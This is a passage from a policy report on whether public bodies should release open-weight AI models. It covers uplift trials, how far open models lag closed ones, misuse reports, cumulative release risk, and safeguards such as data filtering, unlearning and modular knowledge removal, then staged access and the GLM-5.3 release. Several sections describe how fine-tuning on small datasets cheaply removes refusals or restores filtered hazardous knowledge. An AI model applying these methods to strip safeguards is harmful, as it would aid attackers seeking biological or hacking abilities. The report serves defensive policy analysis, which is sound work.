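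Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial was too small for such hard tasks. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people without models to finish, and at the actual rate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

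A rough calculation shows how large a better trial would have to be. The number of people needed in each group is about

*n = 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with the model, and 6.2 is the usual factor for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, *n* comes to about 250, so the trial would need some 500 people for eight weeks. Few public builders could afford that for each release, but several governments could share the cost of one.

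### What mid-2025 models can tell us about current ones

Some of the difficulty in the trial had little to do with the models. Participants had to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether the cells were healthy, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A better model does not improve anyone's manual skill, so this part of the finding probably still holds to some extent.

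The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and 40% of the people who had models never showed them a picture of their work. These are the problems that newer models and more experienced users are most likely to have overcome. Hong and colleagues note that some specialised biology tools already made fewer such errors by the time the study was published, and say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

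The trial used closed models. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so people can probably now download models about as good as those in the trial. For a public body that wants to release a model of roughly mid-2025 ability, the trial is moderately reassuring about the risk from beginners. It doesn't cover trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

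The trial also did not quite measure marginal risk, because it compared people who had a model with people who had only the web. Someone deciding on a release in late 2026 needs to compare people with the new model to people with the best open-weight model already available. A trial designed for that decision would have three groups (web only, web and existing model, web and new model). The difference between the second and third groups would be the uplift from the release.

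### The lag behind closed models

Without such a trial, builders usually compare test scores. For hacking, the most careful public comparison is UK AISI's, published in July 2026, which gave the lag of four to seven months. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a person with some technical background, and the hardest need ten or more years of experience in the field. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it used only a few of them, and thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models.

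Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure for October, with GLM-5.3 trailing by six to seven months in computer security. Between January and May, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across all subjects.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months for the best open-weight model |
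| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

Raschka's estimate of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro is also for general ability. A builder should use the figure for the specific harm in question, since a model can be close to the frontier in mathematics but far behind it in hacking.

A lag measured in months can also correspond to a large difference in ability. Forkast (2026) reports that on the test with 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Closed models had improved unusually fast in the spring, and UK AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. However, Irregular found that at the end of 2025 no publicly tested model could solve any of its long hacking scenarios. Closed models began solving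 them early in 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within months.

With a lag of four to seven months, a new hacking skill that a closed model gains in January would reach open-weight models between May and August. If a public laboratory released a model with the same skill in April, it would give attackers a head start of one to four months. Releasing it in October would add little risk because attackers would already have an alternative, so a model that fails the test in spring can pass it by autumn.

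The comparison depends on choosing a fair alternative. A builder that wants to release its model can make the added risk look small by comparing it with the strongest closed model, as though everybody could use that freely, while one that wants to withhold its model can make the risk look large by comparing it with a web search. Zhang notes that shared baselines are hard to establish. For an attacker who wants to avoid being watched, the best alternative is usually the strongest open-weight model they can afford to run, and a funder could require that comparison in every case.

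### Recorded misuse

Evidence of actual harm would be better than any test score, and the clearest evidence concerns sexual images. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found cases of harm from open image models, and the Internet Watch Foundation's findings on sexual images of children support this.

Cases of hacking with open-weight models are harder to interpret. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models to direct attacks on Asian organisations. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) cites researchers who say that Chinese state-affiliated groups have also used DeepSeek. Attacks by such groups more than doubled after they began using AI to do routine tasks and write malicious software.

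These reports show that hackers find the models useful, but the reports are weaker evidence about the effect of releasing weights, because DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service and an attacker could use either the service or the weights. The doubling does not show how much the AI contributed, since the groups may also have hired more people. A state-affiliated group might well have found another model if DeepSeek had kept its weights private.

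Some criminals clearly want models that nobody else can monitor. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox, a hacking model that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and was built to run on private machines.

*Beyond the Binary* found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by early 2026, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning is reasonable because private use is hard to see. If investigators had a one-in-ten chance of tracing any given attack to downloaded weights, there would still be about a 5% chance that they traced none of 28 such attacks (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). The lack of known disasters is stronger evidence about mass-casualty attacks, which people would notice even if they never learned which model had helped. But models that could help an attacker a lot have been available for only a short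 time.

### Ten acceptable releases

Suppose a government decides that a release is acceptable if it raises the risk of some harm by no more than 5%. Ten models pass, one after another. If each release adds 5% to the risk at that time, the total is

*R₁₀ = R₀ × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 × R₀*

where *R₀* is the risk before the first release. The risk has risen by 63%, although nobody released a model that broke the rule. Bengio and colleagues warn of this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Wallace and colleagues say that developers should consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump.

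The problem comes from measuring each model against the latest alternatives. Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer can use ten small releases to reach a level of danger that the rule would have forbidden in a single release. Ten competing companies would produce the same result without planning to if each published something slightly better than the last.

The 63% figure is not a forecast, because a model no better than its predecessors adds almost no risk, and defences also improve. If defenders reduced the risk by 5% after each release, the total would end about 2% below its starting level. The outcome depends on whether hospitals and software companies repair their systems as fast as developers release better models, and that varies by harm.

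The problem is worse because no existing trial could detect a 5% increase. Hong and colleagues' estimate ranges from a 26% fall to a 162% rise. A builder could run a trial of the same size for each of ten releases, find no significant difference in any of them, and honestly report each time that the model added no measurable risk.

One remedy is to measure from a fixed date and limit the total increase in risk. With a limit of 20%, the government could accept three releases that each raise the risk by 5%, for a total of about 16%. A fourth would bring the total to nearly 22%, so the government would have to withhold that model or wait for better defences. Tse and colleagues recommend a weaker version, in which developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

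A public body can apply a fixed limit to its own models but not to anyone else's. If Chinese and American companies use up the whole 20%, withholding a European model will not bring the risk back down. Counting the companies' releases against a public laboratory that has released nothing is also somewhat unfair, but ignoring them would defeat the limit's purpose, since the danger to a hospital is the same whoever published the model. The limit therefore works best if it serves as a warning that defences need money and bans only models that would add a serious new ability.

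### Passing the test by trailing

Tse and colleagues match the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A release well below that frontier needs only simple checks, one that equals it needs standardised tests, and one that goes beyond it needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit. They would also set a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted access, because nobody can add controls once the weights are released.

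Most public models would pass easily, because they are well behind models that anyone can already download. The capstone model that Sieker and colleagues propose could fail if it reached the frontier, because few or no open-weight models would then match it. The method therefore makes release harder to justify the closer a public programme gets to the frontier.

Supporters of public AI could fairly object that the test leaves out the benefits, which would also be greatest at the frontier. A builder whose model fails a marginal-risk test therefore still has to compare the measured risk with *B* in the formula. A large enough benefit could justify release, though it would have to be very large if the harm were a pandemic.

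The conflict is also smaller if the builder measures each ability separately. A public model could be the best in the world at Estonian or European law and still pass because it is mediocre at hacking. This is much harder for a drug-discovery model, because much of the biology that makes it useful to a hospital laboratory could also make it dangerous.

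## Building in safeguards that survive release

A public laboratory whose model is too good at something dangerous can try to weaken that ability before release instead of withholding the whole model. How much this helps depends on how hard it is for someone else to restore the ability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes safeguards built into a model from add-ons such as content filters, which anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out. Add-ons are still worth publishing, because a city installing a model for its housing office will probably want a filter, and someone unskilled who wants to misuse the model may not bother to remove one.

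Refusal training stays with the weights, but it is weak protection because it changes how a model responds to requests and leaves most of its knowledge in place. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of further training examples can undo it. People also undo it by accident. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on harmless records may weaken its refusals without noticing. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training on enough data can defeat any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing safeguards laborious.

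### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

The most direct approach is to stop the model from learning dangerous material. Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute rate this and full-access audits as the two most important techniques for open-weight models.

The main experiment, in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), used WMDP-Bio instead of real weapons instructions. WMDP-Bio is a public set of biology papers and test questions on subjects such as dual-use virology, which stand in for hazardous knowledge without being very hazardous themselves.

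Their filter had two stages. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 of these papers, and a program searched every training document for them. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. The rest went to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary text. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training the main model did.

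O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They left one model's data unfiltered. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list caught. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a short final stage.

It was hard to test what the models knew, because always picking the longest answer to the original four-choice questions would score 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and in a second test they hid the alternative answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second test. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no apparent decline.

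The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on biology papers of the kind they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly broke those safeguards but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

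One attempt to improve on filtering failed. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers with false information and mixed the results into the final stage of training. The models often scored higher on the hazardous questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Ten thousand steps of further training is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such run at about $50. The computing needed for further training grows with the number of weights, so the same run on a model with 500 billion weights, the size planned for EUROPA, would cost about 70 times as much, or $3,600. It would cost less if the model used only some of its weights for each token.

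Neither sum would deter a well-funded group. Finding the right text to train on may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to put together, and expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect. They admit that nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

The 2026 follow-ups used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, but trained the same design at several sizes to test whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow.

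Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents, because an article about sweet potatoes, for example, may contain one passage about vaccines.

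At the largest size, the resulting model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to using about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both effects grew with model size because the filtered models improved more slowly at medicine than ordinary ones. Filtering also made the models slightly worse at biology.

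Rathi and Radford also tested the worry that a model has to understand a subject to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model trained with medical words filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with whole medical documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

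Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. Developers usually release these models with open weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with up to 3 billion weights. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

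But training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, and this cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. A shortage of data for retraining might protect a language model, but it may do little to protect a protein model because biologists share protein sequences in public databases.

All these models are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues note that when OpenAI's researchers studied gpt-oss, a bigger model, they found one version of filtering ineffective. Developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why.

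### Removing knowledge after training

A builder that discovers the problem after the model is finished can use filtering only if it can afford to train again. Unlearning is cheaper. The builder continues training the model to scramble its internal response to text on the dangerous subject while keeping its response to ordinary text unchanged.

If nobody tampers with the model, this works about as well as filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, one such method, circuit breaking, gave similar results on the hazardous questions and had similarly small effects on other abilities.

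Unlearning gives very fragile protection, though. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. Rathi and Radford found that their largest model needed a thirteenth as much medical text to recover from unlearning as from the removal of medical words. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides hazardous knowledge without removing it.

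### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to make such safeguards tougher by simulating an attack during training and adjusting the weights so that the attack fails. Researchers often report that their own defences survive thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people attack the same models, and the tougher ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Each method also prepares the model for only a narrow range of attacks.

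In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) started much earlier in training. They work at EPFL, one of the two universities behind Apertus. They also used medicine as the stand-in, and first removed the most heavily medical documents, about 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that the model got worse at predicting them.

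The table shows their results for models with about 1 billion weights, as changes relative to a model trained on everything. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts text, so higher is worse.

| What the builder does | Medical text needed to restore the ability (million tokens) | Change in general loss | Change in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes medical documents | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.44 |
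| Removes medical words and phrases | 0.23 | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Removes medical documents, then applies unlearning | 0.15 | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Removes medical documents and suppresses medicine throughout training | 2.09 | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Suppression made the ability about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone, with little loss of general performance. In the smallest model, with 113 million weights, the factor was only three, so the method seems to work better in larger models.

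But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 15 to 20 novels, and 0.01% of the model's training text. An attacker with a modest collection of medical articles would have enough. These figures are much lower than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a small model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer questions.

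### Keeping dangerous abilities in separable parts

Filtering removes knowledge for every user, including vaccine laboratories that need virology. Training a second model with that knowledge for the laboratories would double the cost. GRAM, a method from AE Studio and Anthropic, aims to produce both models from a single training run.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a few small modules to each layer of the model, one for each dangerous subject. With four subjects, the output of the enlarged part of a layer is

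*y = E₀(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x)*

where *x* is the incoming list of numbers, *E₀* is the shared core and *E₁* to *E₄* are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the builder keeps that module and 0 if it deletes it, so one run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of the specialist knowledge therefore ends up in the module.

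For that experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. They added 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance hardly changed. Producing five versions by filtering would have taken five times as much computing. The deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore as filtered knowledge. However, the researchers used only about half a million tokens per subject in that test, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover some of it.

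GRAM works better than filtering when much of the training text is unlabelled, as it would be for a public builder with billions of unsorted web pages. When the researchers labelled only half the text by subject, filtering missed much of the forbidden material, and the filtered model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. The GRAM model did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, perhaps because a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology. Even 60% leaves considerable ability to predict text on the forbidden subjects, although much of a small model's skill at predicting a virology paper is skill at predicting English.

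The method worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would blur the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and may never do so.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, the design that the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge encourages. The builder steers hazardous knowledge into particular experts, fine-tunes the whole model, and removes those experts before the public release. A public body could then release most of a model and still give the complete version to authorised users, such as a vaccine laboratory. The body would have to guard the removed experts as carefully as any secret weights, because a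 thief could combine them with the public file.

### When the knowledge comes from outside

These methods are all meant to control what a model has learned, but people can also give it information when they use it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with its summary. The filtered models answered well, but circuit breaking prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together than alone. No combination worked when the researchers both tampered with the model and gave it the text.

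O'Brien and colleagues think the danger is limited, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. That argument is more reassuring for a single fact in a single paper than for a project that depends on knowing which 50 papers matter and which of them are wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for answers in their own field better than beginners do. The same could be true of models, in which case a filtered model with a search engine would still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one. They knew of no direct test of this in large models, and the value of filtering depends heavily on whether it is true.

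For hacking, there may be nothing to filter out, because attackers and defenders need the same skill at finding flaws, which comes largely from being good at programming. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. GRAM's cybersecurity module does not settle it, because the module learned from research papers and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into systems. The core had still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Moonshot AI reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, but outsiders would have to tamper with the model to find out how long that reduction lasts.

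Filtering also does little about behaviour that requires no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* update says filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against offensive text. A public body can therefore put some trust in a filter for biology, but it should assume that attackers will have full use of a released model's programming skills.

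### Filtering a fully open model

A fully open release lets outsiders check the filter, and they have good reason to. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies say they remove hazardous text, but none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or whether the filtering worked.

Filtering dangerous material out of multilingual training data is especially hard for public builders. A filter that relies on a list of English terms will miss a virology paper in Slovenian, and a consortium that trains on dozens of languages may have nobody who can check them all. If the consortium publishes the data, outside experts such as a Slovenian biologist can look for material the filter missed.

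Filters can also serve political ends. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment techniques, warns that data filtering lets someone suppress chosen information. It adds that filtering or manipulating public data can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. A ministry that can remove virology from training data could remove a corruption scandal the same way, and a start-up that trained on the ministry's published data would build a model with the same gap. Publishing the filter's rules makes such censorship much harder to hide.

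The same openness can help someone undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but held back the removed documents as a precaution. Anyone who has the original collection and the filter can still work out what is missing. Most of the removed text is ordinary published science, so an attacker would mainly save the effort of sorting it, but that effort is part of what might protect a filtered model.

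The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because full openness concerns the text a model learned from, and the removed documents are not part of that. A public builder could publish:

- all the data it trained on
- the subjects it filtered and the number of documents it removed for each
- the filter's error rate in each language
- the results of its tampering tests.

The builder could show the removed documents and the filter's exact settings only to auditors. It should let outsiders examine the data before training starts, because correcting a mistake later may mean retraining the model.

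Copies saved during training, like those published for Prelude 9B, need more care. If a builder filters its data from the beginning, the early copies contain no more hazardous knowledge than the final one. If it relies on unlearning, every copy from before that step still contains the knowledge, and publishing those copies would release it. A builder that uses modules would have to delete the dangerous ones from each copy. Filtering is therefore the easiest of these methods to combine with full openness.

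Existing fully open models set only a limited precedent. Casper and colleagues cite Dolma, the training dataset for Ai2's OLMo, as an example of the common practice of blocking websites with a lot of adult or toxic content. Such filters aren't meant to remove dangerous scientific knowledge, and they would let through a reputable virology journal.

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five groups: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them afterwards. Some are basic, such as how to predict when a model will pick up a dangerous ability from harmless text, and whether tamper resistance can ever be a serious barrier to misuse. Others are more practical, such as how to test the thousands of modified models on sites like Hugging Face, and how to mark a model's weights so that investigators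 can still identify an altered copy.

They argue that solving these problems will take openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Public laboratories could contribute a lot, since they have less commercial reason to keep their filters secret. A laboratory could train filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, small enough to add no real danger, and release both, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Other researchers could then attack both versions and measure what the filter achieved before anyone relied on it for a model the size of EUROPA.

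## Choosing who gets access and in what order

A builder that has filtered its training data may still doubt how well the filtering will withstand tampering. If so, it can limit who gets the model and when. For example, it might admit auditors in January, open a hosted service in March, give copies to a few hospitals in June and publish the weights the following year. It could also stop at any of these stages.

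The table lists six ways of giving access, starting with the most restricted.

| Channel | Purposes it serves | Running cost | Control the builder keeps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit access | Transparency, accountability, some research | Machines without filters, auditors' fees | Nearly all | The builder picks friendly auditors or ignores their findings |
| Hosted public service | Everyday use, accountability | Computers, support and monitoring for as long as the service runs | Filters, repairs, suspension | Budget cuts, surveillance, arbitrary suspension |
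| Hosted fine-tuning | Local languages, specialised work | The same, plus checks on every customer's version | The same, plus a view of the training data | Harmful data gets past the checks, or the operator neglects small users |
| Controlled download for approved users | Private data, independence from suppliers, permanence | Vetting, contracts, inspections | A list of who has copies, and the right to sue them | One holder leaks the file, or poorer institutions can't qualify |
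| Delayed release | Eventually, the same as full release | Hosting and guarding the weights until the date | Everything until release, then nothing | The delay never ends, or the release goes ahead despite bad results |
| Full release | Every purpose except enforcing repairs | Very little, since users pay for their own computers | None over the copies | Nobody can reverse it if misuse follows |

### Access without a copy

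Tse and colleagues say that auditors of an open-weight model need full access to its weights and internal calculations, not just an ordinary account, and that the builder can provide this access on its own machines. *Beyond the Binary*, from the think tank CFG, recommends sandboxes, which are closed environments where researchers can experiment on a model without receiving a copy of its weights. Sandboxes need money, monitoring and maintenance for as long as the research continues.

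A service for the whole public costs far more. According to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for its GLM-5.3 model. At those prices, serving a million people who each make ten short requests a day, with 500 input and 500 output tokens per request, would cost about $29,000 a day, or $10.6 million a year. A public operator might not match a company's prices, and it would also have to pay support staff.

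In return, the operator can screen requests and close accounts, which Anthropic does, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). In a public service, an official could use that power to close a newspaper's account for the wrong reasons, so users need protection against such misuse.

Hosted fine-tuning gives away somewhat more control than it seems to. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can use it to override a model's safeguards even though the operator keeps the weights. The operator should therefore test each adapted version before switching it on. Testing is quick for one university but slow for 5,000 schools, so an operator may be tempted to approve the large customers and neglect the small ones.

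### Copies for approved users

*Beyond the Binary* suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the weights of some frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific benefits. Its examples of this kind of restricted access are dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which require researchers to get approval before using their genetic and health data.

The comparison is useful for designing application forms and contracts, but it is less reassuring about leaks. Suppose *n* institutions hold copies, and each has a chance *q* of leaking its copy in a given year through theft, carelessness or protest. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

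*P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

With *q* at 1%, this is about 3% for three holders, 18% for twenty and 63% for a hundred. The earlier calculation showed that three independent holders reduce a 10% risk of losing access to 0.1%, so a hundred copies would add a lot of danger for very little extra independence. Controlled download suits a few national computing centres much better than every research hospital in Europe.

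The office that vets applicants has a reason to refuse doubtful ones. It will get the blame if one of them leaks the weights, whereas nobody will notice the research that a rejected applicant never did. The office may come to approve famous universities almost automatically and reject a small laboratory in Malawi that lacks a security department. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the office would reduce this problem.

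These measures can't help people who have no institution to apply through. *Beyond the Binary* asks whether models will eventually become too capable for any safe form of openness, "leaving most of the world without access to them". It accepts that this may be the safest course, especially if governments and safety institutes in many countries agree on it. A regional computing centre could preserve some access by holding one copy of a model and running it for universities in ten countries. That would add one possible source of leaks instead of dozens, though the universities would still depend on the centre.

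### What a delay can buy

A delay lets trusted defenders use a model to find security flaws before attackers get it. Suppose they find flaws at a steady rate during a delay of *d* days, and each flaw takes *t* days to repair. By release day they will have repaired a share of the flaws they found equal to

*S = (d − t) / d*

if *d* is longer than *t*, and none if it isn't. When repairs take ten days, a two-week delay leaves time to repair 29% of the flaws and a 90-day delay 89%. When repairs take 30 days, as they might for the machines that run a hospital's scanners, the two-week delay leaves time for none and the 90-day delay for 67%. A builder should therefore find out how long repairs take before it chooses a date.

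Delay also leaves small companies and foreign universities without the model, and safety reviewers can always find one more thing to check. A builder that reviews its decision every six months could keep the weights private for ten years without ever deciding to withhold them that long. A fixed release date has the opposite weakness, since it may arrive before anyone has resolved a worrying test result.

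OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that a delay can be short. *Beyond the Binary* describes how OpenAI, citing safety concerns, postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The company released the weights in August 2025, after Wallace and colleagues carried out the worst-case tests.

### Three decision rules

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai divides models into three zones:

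- Green: the developer publishes the weights, with documentation and some way for users to report problems.
- Yellow: the developer uses staged release, vetted access, limited downloads or a hosted service while it evaluates a release of the weights.
- Red: the model has crossed a line that the developer set in advance, for example on biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

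The developer places a model by considering where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together pose more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues intend this as an overall judgement and give no numbers. A model is green only if its risk is acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards from a copy.

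A model can leave the yellow zone without changing, because hospitals may have repaired their systems in the meantime. But a public download reaches every country at once, so a builder in a well-defended country should also consider hospitals in other countries.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Developers usually manage this much risk by checking users' identities, filtering requests and overseeing how customers use the model, but they lose all three when they publish the weights. A yellow model can go through several stages of hosted or vetted access, but logically it should be green before its weights are released. That requires a change, such as better defences, a less dangerous version of the model, or the arrival of similar models elsewhere.

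CFG proposes that a model should be open in proportion to how safe its developer has shown it to be. This gives roughly four tiers: public download for most models, downloads for credentialed researchers, sandboxes, and no release. The proposal differs from the zones mainly in having government AI safety institutes lead in setting the thresholds and test methods. CFG also recommends the "safety case", in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports each with evidence and argument.

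CFG's scheme seems to assign downloads and sandboxes the wrong way round. It offers controlled downloads to vetted researchers who need the riskier models, and sandboxes to a wider group doing less risky work. Sandboxes would make more sense for the most dangerous models, even when the researchers are trustworthy, because downloaded weights can leak, while a sandbox keeps them in one place.

Thinking Machines Lab has the simplest rule, to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. The company assesses both the model and the conditions it will be released into, including whether defenders are ready. Its options before releasing the weights include a monitored hosted service, hosted fine-tuning and vetted access for defenders. It reviews the choice as evidence comes in, and wants to move through the stages quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

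This rule makes it harder for a delay to become permanent, because the builder has to keep reassessing whether it can open the model further. Its weak point is the word "supports", which doesn't specify how to treat uncertain evidence. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a government would accept success becoming up to 1.5 times as likely, a builder that uses the best estimate can release the weights, but one that uses the top of the range must withhold them. A public body that adopts the rule should say beforehand which figure it will use.

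Suppose a public laboratory finishes a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight model. Under all three rules, the laboratory would probably start with hosted or vetted access. Six months later, two companies publish the weights of equally capable models. Thinking Machines judged its Inkling model mainly by the risk it added to existing open-weight models, so its rule would now favour release. CFG's rule would not necessarily favour it, since a rival's dangerous release doesn't show that the laboratory's model is safe. Tse and colleagues also consider which models are already available, but they want developers to monitor the total risk from successive releases as well.

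### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is a good test of staging, because the company announced its plan in advance and outsiders later tested the result.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, this ability "developed faster than we expected". In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test with 41 browser flaws, which is more than double GLM-5.2's score.

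Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its safety assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners would use the model first. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously said publicly that it was delaying weights for safety reasons. Concordia AI later wrote its framework with Z.ai, and this release is the framework's example of good staging.

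Wider access soon followed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published while the weights were still pending, lists subscriptions starting at $18 a month and paid access for other companies' software. The partners' exclusive access therefore ended before the weights were released. Two weeks from the announcement would have been August 28, but Interconnects' index dates the release of the weights to September 4.

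*Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, describes the hosted service's three layers of protection. The first blocked abusive requests before they reached the model, the second checked a task's purpose while the model worked on it, and the third was the model's training to refuse. Z.ai said openly in August that only the third would still work once the weights were public.

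Government testers published their results after that. On September 17, the American government's CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in computer security. On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

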